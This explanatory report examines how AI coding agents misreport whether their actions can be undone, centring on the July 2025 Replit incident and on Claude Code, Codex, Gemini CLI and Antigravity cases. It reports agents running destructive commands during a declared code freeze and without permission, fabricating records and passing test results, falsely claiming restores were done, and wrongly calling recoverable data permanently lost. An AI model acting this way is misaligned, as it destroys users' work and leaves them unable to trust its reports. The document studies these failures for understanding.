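# AI agents misreporting whether their own actions can be undone

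## What it takes to undo an agent's action, and how an agent can misreport it

An AI agent is a language model that acts step by step through tools such as a shell, a file editor or a database connection. The program around the model, called the harness, runs its tool calls, asks the user for approval and sometimes saves checkpoints of earlier states. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor often work on the user's own machine with the user's privileges, so a mistaken command can delete or overwrite almost anything the user could. After such a mistake, many users ask the agent whether they can recover the lost work, and its answer can be wrong in three ways.

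In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a platform for building and hosting software by chat, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told him a rollback to an earlier saved state would not work. Lemkin then retrieved the data himself, according to Gil at Gizmodo. This is a false report of permanent loss, in which an agent says data cannot be recovered when it can.

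A false report of recoverability errs in the other direction and promises a way back that is not there. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In one of them Claude Code ran two commands in git, the version-control system that most programmers use, while assuring the user that the operations were safe. The commands destroyed hours of development work. (Strictly speaking, "safe" promises that nothing will need restoring. But a user who believes it makes no copy first, so the effect is much the same.)

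In another report on the same list, Codex twice deleted files that the user had not yet committed to git, then claimed to have restored them from git. A false claim that an undo is complete is the easiest kind of misreport to disprove, because the user can check whether the files are back.

### Restoration and compensation

Classical planning, an older branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, calls an action reversible if some further sequence leads back to the starting state. *POLAR* (2026), a guard that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, builds on that definition. The definition doesn't specify who would carry out the further sequence or what copy they would restore from, which is most of what a user whose files were deleted wants to know.

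*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, preprint, November 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the prior state in full, through an accessible version history or a copy made before the action. The principal, the paper's term for the person or agent whose access is in question, must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The first condition can be met without the second, because an audit log can hold every value of a deleted record while the user has no permission to write any of them back.

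They sort actions into five classes on this basis.

| Class | What recovery takes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading a file |
| R1, restorable | The principal writes back a saved earlier state; no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private document after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Booking a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fixed fee |
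| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access to a shared system |
| R4, irreversible | No route exists | Sending a confidential file to a stranger, or destroying the only copy of a photograph |

The most serious effect of an action sets its class, and anything the classifier does not recognize counts as R4. Each class has a suggested policy. For example, an agent may act freely at R0, may act and then notify the user at R1, and should never act on its own at R4. The labels on particular tools are still drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample of them with AI assistance, only about half of the ratings matched.

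The line between R1 and R2 separates restoration from compensation. Restoration brings back the earlier state itself. Compensation reaches some other state that the principal agrees to live with, at a cost somebody can name beforehand. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, put the difference formally. Let exec(*a*) be the effect on the outside world of running action *a*. The action is reversible if there is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that

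$$\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{id},$$

which means that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ amounts to doing nothing. Setting a flag and unsetting it fits. A compensable action has no such inverse, only a follow-up that leaves the world acceptable, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and loses the fee.

The two schemes disagree about e-mail. Zhai and colleagues count a sent message as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even where the sender can delete the stored message, since the reader may already know what it contained. The stricter reading seems better for deciding how an agent should answer a worried user. The agent cannot undo the e-mail, though it may well be able to limit the damage. If it confuses the two, it gives a false report of recoverability even when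 all its technical facts are correct. *Task-State Governance* (2026) addresses this problem in a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces. To prevent what the paper calls a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility", the rollback dialog previews which steps the system would restore or replay and marks the effects that the system cannot compensate automatically.

Even an exact restoration can do harm. If a colleague has edited the same file since the agent's mistake, restoring the old version also erases the colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat the survival of later work as a separate test.

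### Where a deleted file may still exist

Deleting a file in Windows File Explorer or the macOS Finder normally moves it to the Recycle Bin or the Trash, where it stays until someone empties the bin or the system clears old items. Agents mostly delete files through a shell, where the usual commands (`rm` on Linux and macOS, `del` and `rmdir` on Windows) skip the bin. These commands remove the file's entry from the file system and free the space it occupied.

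What happens to the bytes after that depends on the hardware. On a magnetic disk they usually stay readable until new data overwrites them, and recovery software can sometimes find them. With a solid-state drive, the operating system normally sends a TRIM command, which marks those blocks as unused. The drive then erases them on its own schedule, and recovery software mostly reads zeros. Some systems send TRIM at once, others send it in a weekly batch, and some external enclosures never pass it on. So an agent cannot honestly promise that recovery software will retrieve the data, and often cannot rule it out either.

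Whether git can restore a file depends on the file's status. Once somebody has committed a file, git holds that version and can write it back. Git can't restore an untracked file, which nobody has ever added to the repository. If a tracked file has been edited since the last commit, `git restore` brings back the committed version, but the newer edits are lost. An agent can easily misreport this as a completed undo, because the command succeeds and a file appears, even though it is an older version. One of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describes something similar. Claude Code deleted a user's unstaged files, brought back old ones as a supposed recovery and then deleted everything again.

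Work deleted in git can also be easier to recover than it seems. In another entry on their list, Claude Code ran `git stash drop` and "permanently" deleted three days of work that the user had set aside. By default, git's automatic clean-up keeps unreferenced objects that are less than two weeks old, so a dropped stash normally stays in the repository for a while, and someone who knows the right command can often recover it. The work may have been unrecoverable by the time anyone looked, but the drop command alone does not make it so, and people can misjudge this as easily as agents do.

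A snapshot records the state of a disk or a database at one moment. It often shares storage with the live data, which makes it quick to create and means it takes up little extra space. It protects well against a bad edit, but it may not protect against the loss of the whole volume, because it can be lost too. A backup is a copy meant to survive the loss of the original. Ordinary git repositories have the same weakness as snapshots, because git keeps the project's history in a folder inside the project. In one case on the list by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code ran a recursive deletion one level too high and destroyed that folder, along with more than 76 commits that the user had not yet pushed to a server. Saying that all the work had been committed would have been true, but it would not have helped the user recover it.

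On a hosted service, recovering deleted data also depends on the provider, which neither the user nor the agent controls. Many providers mark data as deleted but keep it for days or weeks before erasing it. Customers can sometimes restore it with a button and sometimes have to ask support staff. If they have to ask, the data is recoverable but neither the user nor the agent can restore it directly, which makes the deletion R3 under Waghmare and Sufi's second condition. An agent's statement that the data is recoverable may also be right on Monday and wrong a week later, because the retention window ends.

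Real outcomes vary accordingly. Of the incidents whose recoverability Zhong and colleagues could establish, 31% were easy to recover from, for instance with a git command, and 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups. Another 17% ended in partial loss and 23% in total loss. People are probably more likely to post about a catastrophe than a quick fix, so the true share of easy recoveries may be higher. Either way, assuming by default that the damage is permanent, or that it can be undone, is not sensible.

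### One command, four correct answers

Suppose an agent runs `rm -rf reports`, which deletes the `reports` folder and everything in it, and the user asks whether the folder can be recovered.

| Setting | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Internal solid-state drive, no copy anywhere | Almost certainly not. Recovery software might find remnants if TRIM has not yet cleared the blocks, so stop writing to the disk. |
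| Every file committed to a git repository that still exists | Yes. The user or the agent can restore the last committed version now, with no fixed deadline. Edits made since that commit are lost. |
| Folder synced to a cloud service that keeps deleted files for 30 days | Yes, for 30 days. The user can restore it from the service's website, and should do so there because the sync has probably removed the folder from other devices too. |
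| Rented server whose provider keeps nightly backups for seven days | Yes, but only the provider's staff can do it, from last night's backup and within the week. Anything written since then is lost. |

The agent runs the same command in every row and sees no output, because `rm` prints no message when it succeeds. Whether and how the deletion can be undone depends on facts found elsewhere, in a repository, a subscription or a contract. *PERMANENCE*, a training environment meant to teach models to predict recoverability, builds on the same observation. In its simulated file system, git repository and database, the same action can receive different recoverability levels depending on the state of the system at the time.

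The cloud row also shows why it matters whose access is in question. The user can restore the folder with a few clicks, but an agent confined to the shell may have no way to reach that website, so from its side the deletion needs a human and looks like R3. The agent would be accurate if it said "I can't recover this," but the similar sentence "This can't be recovered" would falsely report permanent loss.

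What a command deletes can depend on more than its text. In another report collected by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code was deleting working copies of a project on Windows. The folders contained junctions, which are links that make one directory appear inside another, and the deletion followed them into the user's Windows profile folders. An agent that judged the damage from its command alone would have reassured the user about the working copies and missed the deletions in the profile folders.

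### What the agent has to go on

When the question comes, an agent has its transcript, whatever it learned in training about the product, and anything it goes and checks.

The transcript records an agent's commands and the text they returned. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' ability to recover from faults, separates this agent-visible return from the external side effect, meaning the change in the database, the repository or the account balance. The two can differ. In an experiment reported in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on a shopping site, received a forged success response from the network, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. An agent that types a restore command, sees no error and reports success is making the same inference, even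 when the response is not forged. In long sessions, the transcript can also lose details, including the user's own instructions, because harnesses compress older parts to save space.

The harness itself can also give a false impression that changes were undone. In *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a reply acknowledges a known bug in which returning to a checkpoint fails: "The chat looks reverted, but the files stay modified." Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's situation into its epistemic state (the context it has accumulated) and the state of the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can restore the outside world only as far as the agent's actions can be undone. A restored conversation is therefore not evidence that the files were restored. Worse, an agent whose context is cut back to before a mistake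 also loses its record of having made it.

What a model learns in training is general and stops at a cutoff date. Its training data may show that many hosting services offer rollback, but not whether the service it is using does, on the current plan, for databases as well as code. In Replit's case, The Stack pointed out that the company's public quick-start documentation described a rollback that covers database changes. Answers based on training can also vary. *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025), Creative Collaboration's repost of an article by Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, explains that a model may describe its own capabilities slightly differently each time, even when the prompt is identical, because text generation is partly random.

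Only checking gives an agent evidence about the particular machine and account it acted on. It can list the repository's history, look in the Trash, read the provider's current documentation, or query the provider's interface for backups, if it has the permissions. When the agent cannot check, it should say that it does not know and tell the user where they could look.

### Timing and intent

An agent's false belief before it acts can cause the loss itself, as when it deletes a folder because it wrongly believes the contents are committed to version control. A false report after the deletion does harm by influencing what the user does next, such as giving up on a backup, rebuilding the files by hand, or continuing work that overwrites disk blocks that could still be recovered.

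Tools that rate actions beforehand address only the first problem. Waghmare and Sufi's classes describe calls that succeed as requested and don't cover malfunctions. Even if an action is correctly rated R1, the command could follow a junction into the wrong directory, and the agent would then need to find out what the command actually did.

Whether the agent meant to deceive is a separate question, and there is little evidence on it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints about agents, classifies misrepresentations by subject, which doesn't require knowing the agent's motive. It counts 679 cases in which agents misdescribed their own actions, 213 in which they misdescribed the state of the environment, and 204 in which they misdescribed their tools or capabilities. A false report of a completed undo belongs in the first category. A false report of permanent loss can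 belong in the second if the agent was wrong about the data, or in the third if it was wrong about the rollback button.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, likewise compare each claim with the work records. They distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that go further than the records support, and they note that an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Of 435 reports they sampled from real coding sessions, 37% contained at least one claim of either kind. The distinction is useful for claims about reversibility, because "this data is gone for good" is very often unsupported but can still be true. Confabulation is the usual name for a plausible statement made without records to support it, and the word implies nothing about intent.

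Zhong and colleagues use stronger language, writing that the agent "actively lies" in 11% of the reports with a known reaction. They count invented recovery steps as lies. Their evidence is public incident reports, which can show that a statement was false but seldom why the model produced it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) documents agents overstating their work even when the prompts contained no pressure or instruction to lie or conceal anything.

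An agent's admission that it lied about a backup needs checking, just like its other self-reports. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception between agents, scored false statements against reference documents and separately asked each agent whether it had said anything it believed false at the time. In 2,768 transcripts, the agent admitted to a falsehood although the scorer had flagged none. The researchers re-checked the statements these agents had listed and found no verifiable falsehood in 1,973 of the cases.

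## The Replit rollback that the agent called impossible, July 2025

In the second week of July 2025, Jason Lemkin started building an app with Replit's agent and posting about it on X nearly every day. He was "vibe coding", or describing the software in ordinary language and having a model write the code. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts, which also ran on Replit. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack (2025).

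Lemkin's posts are the main evidence for what happened. They include screenshots of his chat with the agent, but The Stack noted that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which held the live records.

### From the code freeze to the rollback

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. A file of standing instructions called `replit.md` told the Replit agent to make no more changes without explicit permission, but nothing prevented it from running a command anyway. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, a later account from Lemkin's company SaaStr, counts eleven warnings in capital letters. Lemkin concluded that nobody could enforce a freeze on a platform like Replit.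 According to Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025), he added that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

Reports disagree about the day of the deletion. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces a post of 18 July, headed Day 9, in which Lemkin wrote that a productive "yesterday" had ended with the agent deleting the database. That puts the deletion late on 17 July, or Day 8. Gil's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* also gives Day 8. Athrappully's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (2025) gives Day 9, when most of the posts about the deletion appeared. The agent said the lost data covered 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, figures that SaaStr later repeated.

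80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent first telling Lemkin that the system had worked at his last login, that the database now appeared empty, and that something in between had cleared the data. The agent mentioned no action of its own in that answer, but later named a command it had run without permission, `npm run db:push`.

By Lemkin's account, the agent then told him that Replit's built-in rollback did not support databases, that a rollback was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. He believed it, and posted that there was "No ability to rollback" and that he would never trust Replit again. Landymore reports in *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible* that he tried the rollback anyway and it worked. His post announcing this is also dated 18 July, so he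 had probably believed the false report for a day at most.

Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune and Gil credit Lemkin. Fast Company's exclusive with Masad, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit, and SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. The accounts may differ only in wording, since Lemkin used a feature that Replit runs. Still, the deletion's class in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme depends on whether Lemkin could start the rollback himself, which would make it restorable (R1), or needed Replit's staff, which would make it R3. His own post suggests that he could start it himself.

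Some of the press missed the correction. Analytics India Magazine stated as fact that nobody could reverse the operation, citing "the AI's own logs", apparently meaning the chat messages in Lemkin's screenshots. On 23 July, five days after Lemkin had posted that the rollback worked, Athrappully still wrote that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, in an article that also quoted Masad on the one-click restore.

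### What the rollback covered

According to the quick-start documentation that The Stack quoted, a rollback returned the app to an earlier checkpoint and discarded all later changes, "as well as any database changes and AI conversation context". The documentation also described the rollback as affecting the "entire development environment", which a user with live data might reasonably have taken to exclude the production database.

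Replit later acknowledged that, until July 2025, its apps had used a single database for both development and live customer data, according to a statement reproduced by PulseAugur, which collects company announcements. SaaStr had not known this. The shared database let an agent working on SaaStr's app delete live records, and it is probably also why rolling back the development environment restored them.

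Replit had launched the rollback feature two months earlier, in May, under the name App History. Neon (2025), the company that supplied Replit's databases, described at the time how it worked. Neon's storage keeps the past states of a database as well as the present one, typically for up to seven days. To preview a checkpoint, Replit asks Neon for a branch, a new database that points to the stored state at the checkpoint's exact time without copying the data. To roll back, Replit makes that branch the app's current database and restores the matching version of the code.

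This makes the agent's second claim, that it had destroyed all versions, implausible as well as wrong. A command that empties a database adds a new state to the history and leaves the earlier ones intact. To destroy them, the agent would have had to delete the stored history itself, and neither Lemkin nor Replit reported that it did.

A correct answer on the evening of 17 July would therefore have been roughly that Lemkin could restore the data himself from any checkpoint made before the deletion, probably until about 24 July, but would lose whatever he or the agent had done after that checkpoint. The rollback would also bring back any false entries that were in the database at the checkpoint. According to Neon, a rollback also resets the agent to the information it had at the checkpoint, so the agent would afterwards have no record of the deletion or of having called it permanent.

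### The fabrications came first

Lemkin used the word "lied" for several different things, and many reports conflate them. SFist, for example, wrote that the agent fabricated reports and user data to cover up the deletion, but the dated evidence indicates that most of the fabrication happened before the deletion.

| Date (2025) | Lemkin's day | What Lemkin reported |
|---|---|---|
| By 13 July | 4 | The agent invents people and reports, and writes fake entries over real ones |
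| 16 July | 7 | The agent admits to being "lazy and deceptive" |
| 17 July | 8 | Fake data, fake reports and false unit-test results "all day"; an apology letter that leaves out the worst facts; the deletion, late in the day |
| 18 July | 9 | The deletion becomes public, with a further complaint about test results; the claim that rollback is impossible; the successful rollback |

The entries for Days 4 and 7 follow Gil. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the complaint about fake data and test results to 17 July, and heise online's *Artificial intelligence* also describes the fabrications before the deletion. The best-known detail, some 4,000 fictional users, is harder to date because Cybernews and LatestLY both report it without giving a day.

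Only the false test results overlap with the deletion. In the thread about the lost database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had lied "again" by claiming that unit tests (small automatic checks that a piece of code works) had passed, and that he found out only when batch processing failed. This claim and the agent's first answer, that something had cleared the data, could both count as concealing the deletion.

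The agent's claim that a rollback was impossible made its mistake look worse than it was, whereas the records and passing tests it had invented made its work look better. An agent trying to hide the damage would have had little reason to exaggerate it. Even if the earlier falsehoods were attempts to deceive, which nobody has established, they are weak evidence that the rollback claim was too.

### Did the agent lie?

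Lemkin was less sure that the agent had lied than the headlines suggested. In the post that 80 Level quotes, he asked why Replit had "lied" (the quotation marks are his), and then asked why it did not know how the feature worked. These are rival explanations, because lying ordinarily requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, and an agent that did not know about the feature was only mistaken. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or been unaware of the recovery options. He later told the magazine that all AIs "lie" and that this is as much a feature as a bug, using the word to mean unreliability in general.

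Cybernews quotes a video in which Lemkin said the agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose". He was talking about what he called a weekend of lying, and Cybernews ties the remark to the fake data and test results. The remark has no clear connection to the rollback.

Masad gave missing documentation as a reason in his post of 20 July, writing that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. LatestLY quotes the same words along with the remedy, a forced search of Replit's documentation. According to SFist, Replit later attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination", the usual word for a model's fluent but false output. Missing documentation would explain why the agent lacked the right answer, and "hallucination" describes the confident answer it gave anyway.

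Replit had an interest in this account, since a gap in documentation is easier to fix than an agent that deceives its users. The account is still plausible, and the dates give it some support. According to Neon, Replit's older rollback covered code but not the database, which was added with App History in mid-May. Anthropic released both Claude models later that month, so their training data can hardly have covered the launch. An agent answering from training alone might have described the product as it was before App History. Even Replit (2025) didn't mention that the new "time travel" through a project's history restored data when it described the feature in its changelog of 16 May.

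None of this explains the claim about destroyed versions, which the agent could not have checked in a manual and needed to check against the list of checkpoints. That claim also conflicts with the agent's claim that rollback did not cover databases, because such a feature would have kept no database versions to destroy. Lemkin was paraphrasing, though, and the agent may have made the two claims in separate messages. Both seem to be reasons the agent produced for a conclusion it had already reached.

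Confabulation is the best-supported description of the agent's claim. A transcript in which the agent opened a list of working checkpoints and then told Lemkin that there were none would be evidence of a lie, and Lemkin did not publish enough of the conversation to rule that out. Identifying the more general causes of such errors requires controlled tests rather than a single incident.

The Stack criticized Lemkin more than the agent, asking whether he had been gullible to believe a model without reading the manual. This criticism is partly fair, because he could have found the manual's sentence about database changes in minutes. But Replit sold the product to people who do not program, and he was asking Replit's own agent about a Replit feature.

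### "Panicked", and 95 out of 100

Much of what the public knows about the deletion comes from the agent's later answers to Lemkin's questions. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one of the questions: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" In the reply quoted by LatestLY, the agent said yes, it had deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze. The reply added only the word "active" to what Lemkin had already said, so it is poor evidence for the deletion, its extent, the lack of permission or the freeze, though Masad's post independently confirms the deletion.

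The agent wrote that it had "panicked". In its longest account, it wrote that it saw the database appeared empty, panicked, and ran `db:push`, believing this to be safe because Drizzle, the library that managed the database's structure, had reported "No changes detected". A log would show whether the agent ran the command and what Drizzle returned, but not whether the agent panicked. Panic is hardly needed to explain the error, because relying on a tool's reassuring message is an ordinary mistake in reasoning. People often write that they panicked when they apologize for an error, so a model trained on human text can easily produce the phrase when asked to account for one.

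The parts of the agent's confession that can be checked also have problems. By its account, the database already looked empty before it ran the command that it blamed for emptying it. Drizzle's message also normally means that the database's structure already matches the code; if so, the command should have been harmless. Perhaps an earlier command had done the damage, or the first queries had failed for some other reason. The agent also told Lemkin that he had immediately said "No" and "Stop", which is hard to reconcile with Fast Company's account, in which he returned to the project and found the records gone. Masad confirmed that the agent deleted the data, but promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened. Several news reports treated the agent's detailed confession as if it were a log.

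Lemkin also had the agent score its own behaviour, and it gave itself 95 out of 100 on what Tom's Hardware calls the data catastrophe scale. Nobody had defined the scale, so the number has no fixed meaning, and a second request might well have produced a different one. If it measured lasting damage, it was far too high, because the data came back within about a day. The score may only reflect the agent's false belief that the data couldn't be recovered, or the tone of the conversation.

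The agent also said in its confession that it had destroyed "months" of Lemkin's work in seconds. This claim was repeated more widely than the score, and 80 Level put it in a headline. Lemkin was on his ninth day with the project. The contacts may have taken longer to collect, but the claim of "months" is at least unsupported.

Lemkin asked the agent to write the 17 July apology letter to Replit's team about the fabrications, and complained that the letter was full of half-truths and hid the worst facts. So within about a day, the agent understated one set of failures and overstated the permanence of another, even though it expressed contrition for both.

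Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a really bad idea, and uses Lemkin's demand for an apology as his example. Questions about guilt, such as "Why did you do this?", also don't help establish what can be recovered, and mostly prompt the model to make up a story. A more useful question is "Which checkpoints exist from before 17 July?", because the user can check the answer on the screen.

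### What Replit changed

Masad announced most of the remedies in his post of 20 July. NDTV (2025) lists separate development and production databases, staging environments (test copies of an app), a one-click restore, a chat-only planning mode and a refund for Lemkin. Masad's post also included the documentation search, the only one of these measures that deals with the agent's false statement that a rollback was impossible. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separate databases went into beta. Replit released the planning mode as Plan Mode.

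| Change | What it does | Effect on a false claim that data is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | Keeps the agent away from live data by default | None, but fewer users will need to ask |
| One-click restore | Returns the project to a checkpoint | None; Lemkin already had a working rollback |
| Forced documentation search | Makes the agent consult Replit's documentation before it answers | Can correct a wrong belief about what the product does |
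| Planning-only mode | Lets the user talk to the agent without letting it change anything | None, though it is a safer place to ask about recovery |

Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of Replit's blog, likewise describes an improved ability to consult documentation before responding. SaaStr welcomed this as the answer to what it called the deception, but wrote only that the agent would now "presumably" describe recovery options accurately. That caution is sensible, because a documentation search could have corrected the claim that rollback did not support databases, but not the claim that all versions were gone. To correct that, the agent needed access to the checkpoints and some reason to look.

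The remedy also depends on the agent reading the right page to the end, and the right answer has since changed. A 2026 version of Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* opens by promising that users never have to worry about losing their work, and it lists database contents among the things a checkpoint preserves. Further down, it explains that a rollback leaves the database alone by default. Users must tick an option to include the development database, and the rollback does not restore the production database. Replit offers a separate point-in-time restore for production, with seven days of history on its Core plan and 28 days on Pro and Teams. Replit's *Data recovery* adds that people with read-only access to an app can't restore its database.

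The claim that Replit's rollback does not cover the live database was false in July 2025 but is now true, although the data can still be recovered by another route. An agent relying on the 2025 documentation would now make the opposite mistake and promise that a rollback restores the live records. If the user accepted the default settings, the code would return to its earlier state, but both databases would stay as they were.

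## What Gemini CLI, Antigravity and Claude Cowork said about deleted personal files

Replit's storage kept a history of the database that the agent emptied, so the data survived. Files on a personal computer have no such history unless someone has set one up.

The best-known losses involve Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent; Antigravity, Google's coding environment built around agents; and Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on files in folders the user picks. Users also reported wiped drives on company forums in mid-2026. The table includes two of those reports, which nobody has verified.

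| Case | Command | What the agent said about recovery | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | `mkdir`, then `move` | The loss was irreversible | Apparently the missing files, which the user found in the root of his C: drive |
| Antigravity, December 2025 | `rmdir` with the `/q` flag | The files had bypassed the Recycle Bin because of `/q` | No recovery reported |
| Claude Cowork, February 2026 | `rm -rf` | Nothing, in the words that the press quoted | Tens of thousands of files, from iCloud |
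| Cursor, June 2026 (unverified) | Not given | Not given | Nothing usable |
| Antigravity, July 2026 (unverified) | `rmdir /s /q \` | Disk recovery was the only way, though OneDrive might hold copies | Most of the files, from the cloud |

### How Gemini CLI "lost" a folder of files

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying out AI coding tools, opened Gemini CLI in a test folder on his Windows machine. He asked it to rename the folder it was in and to move the files into one called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent could not rename its own working folder, so it ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to create the new folder inside the parent folder (`..`), then `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to move the files into it.

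Gupta's post about this has since disappeared, but Vanlightly summarized it in *Remediation*. By that account, `mkdir` failed and the agent carried on as if it had worked. It moved each file to the missing folder, listed the original folder, saw no files there and declared this stage complete.

The post also explained where the files had gone, and a copy of the Hacker News discussion on frontpage preserves the explanation. If the destination folder does not exist, `move` treats its name as a new name for the file. Suppose the test folder held `budget.csv`, `notes.txt` and `photo.jpg`:

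1. `mkdir` fails, so no folder called `anuraag_xyz project` exists.
2. The agent moves `budget.csv`. Windows finds no folder of that name and renames the file `anuraag_xyz project`.
3. The agent moves `notes.txt`, which takes the same name and overwrites `budget.csv`.
4. The agent moves `photo.jpg`, which overwrites `notes.txt`.

One file remains, with the wrong name and no extension, and it contains the photo. Slashdot, relaying a Mashable report, repeated that only the last file had survived.

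The agent's check could not have caught this, because the original folder is empty after step 4 whether or not all three files arrived safely. The agent had to list the destination to tell the two outcomes apart.

When Gupta asked for the operation to be reversed, the agent worked from its own record, which showed three files in a new folder. Moving them back out couldn't work because the folder didn't exist. Even an agent that had worked out what happened could only have renamed the surviving file to `photo.jpg`. Its record held the names of the other two files but not their contents, so it couldn't restore them. Vanlightly calls this gap between the agent's picture of the disk and its actual state "mental model drift". He doubts he would want an agent in that condition to attempt a repair, because it might do more damage.

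After several failed searches, the agent told Gupta that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent his files "to an unknown location". It said it could not search outside the project folder. Then it concluded that it had lost his data and called this "an unacceptable, irreversible failure".

### The files in the root folder

Several people in the Hacker News discussion noticed technical problems with the overwriting story. Two commenters said that in Command Prompt, one of the two common Windows shells, `move` stops with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file" when moving several files to a folder that doesn't exist. In PowerShell, the other shell, `move` is short for Move-Item. According to Microsoft's documentation, Move-Item in that case gives the first file the folder's name and then displays an error because that file already exists. In both shells,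 most or all of the files would have stayed where they were, but the agent reported that the original folder was empty.

The files could still have been overwritten if the agent moved them one at a time and Command Prompt didn't ask for confirmation before replacing each one, as it normally does except when running a batch file. But then the last file moved should have been on the desktop under the folder's name, and a commenter who went through the command output found no such file. Gupta had warned readers that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI.

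The last comment in the copied thread quotes a correction that Gupta posted on GitHub: "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search." He apologized for raising the alarm. The quotation is second-hand, but the comment links to the original, and the correction fits the evidence better than the explanation that the files were overwritten. The files left the original folder, so `move` presumably had a valid destination, which suggests that `mkdir` had worked.

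How they ended up in the root folder is less clear. One commenter guessed that the agent's commands ran from a different folder than expected. The path `..` means the parent of whichever folder the shell is in, so `mkdir` could have created the new folder somewhere neither Gupta nor the agent looked. Another commenter wondered whether `mkdir` had failed because the parent folder was outside the agent's sandbox, the area the harness lets it work in. Nobody in the thread confirmed either explanation.

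With the same three files, the competing accounts come out as follows.

| Account of the move | Where the files are afterwards | What the agent's undo finds in the new folder |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own record | In `anuraag_xyz project`, one level up | All three files |
| Gupta's first explanation | `photo.jpg` survives under the folder's name; the other two are gone | No such folder |
| Command Prompt, as commenters describe it | All three are still in the original folder | No such folder, and nothing to undo |
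| PowerShell, as Microsoft documents it | `budget.csv` has the folder's name; the other two have not moved | No such folder |
| Gupta's correction | In the root of the C: drive | Nothing at the recorded location |

Vanlightly's argument about undo therefore still holds after the correction, even though he accepted the overwriting story. The agent's undo works only if its record is accurate. If the record is wrong, the undo fails in the same way whether the files are destroyed, untouched or in another folder. The failed undo showed that the agent's record was wrong, but not that the data was gone.

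If Gupta's correction is accurate, the agent's last message falsely reported permanent loss. Its earlier report of success was closer to the truth, since the files had moved and only the location was wrong. In the last message, the agent also said that it had sent the files to an unknown location and could not search outside one folder. Those facts should have prevented the error, because they support saying "I can't find them from here" but not "irreversible".

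The harness made the mistake easier to make, because the agent could apparently run shell commands that wrote outside the project folder but could not search there afterwards. Gupta had no such limit and could have searched the whole drive for the file by running `dir C:\budget.csv /s`. The originals still existed, so he needed no backup and faced no deadline.

He did not look at first, and in the correction he partly blamed the agents for that, writing that Gemini's responses and the later "analysis" by Gemini and Claude had sent him down "a bad rabbit hole". After one model had reported the files lost, he used models to explain the loss, and they gave a detailed explanation of something that had probably not happened. He could easily have tested this explanation by running the command on three dummy files, as the commenters more or less did.

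The correction is much less widely reported than the original story. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes the files as permanently deleted and repeats the claim that the moves overwrote all but one. An editor's note there refers readers to GitHub issue 4586 for Gupta's own report, where he also posted the correction. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) also refers to "irreversible data loss", in a summary labelled as AI-generated. It is dated 25 July, so it may predate the correction. A tally of unrecoverable losses based on these databases would include this incident.

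### Right about the Recycle Bin, wrong about the flag

Landymore recalls in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* that in December 2025 a programmer complained that one of Google's agents had wiped his hard drive when it was supposed to delete a file cache. The agent was Antigravity's. It had run `rmdir`, which deletes folders, and it told the user that the command's `/q` flag had made the files bypass the Recycle Bin.

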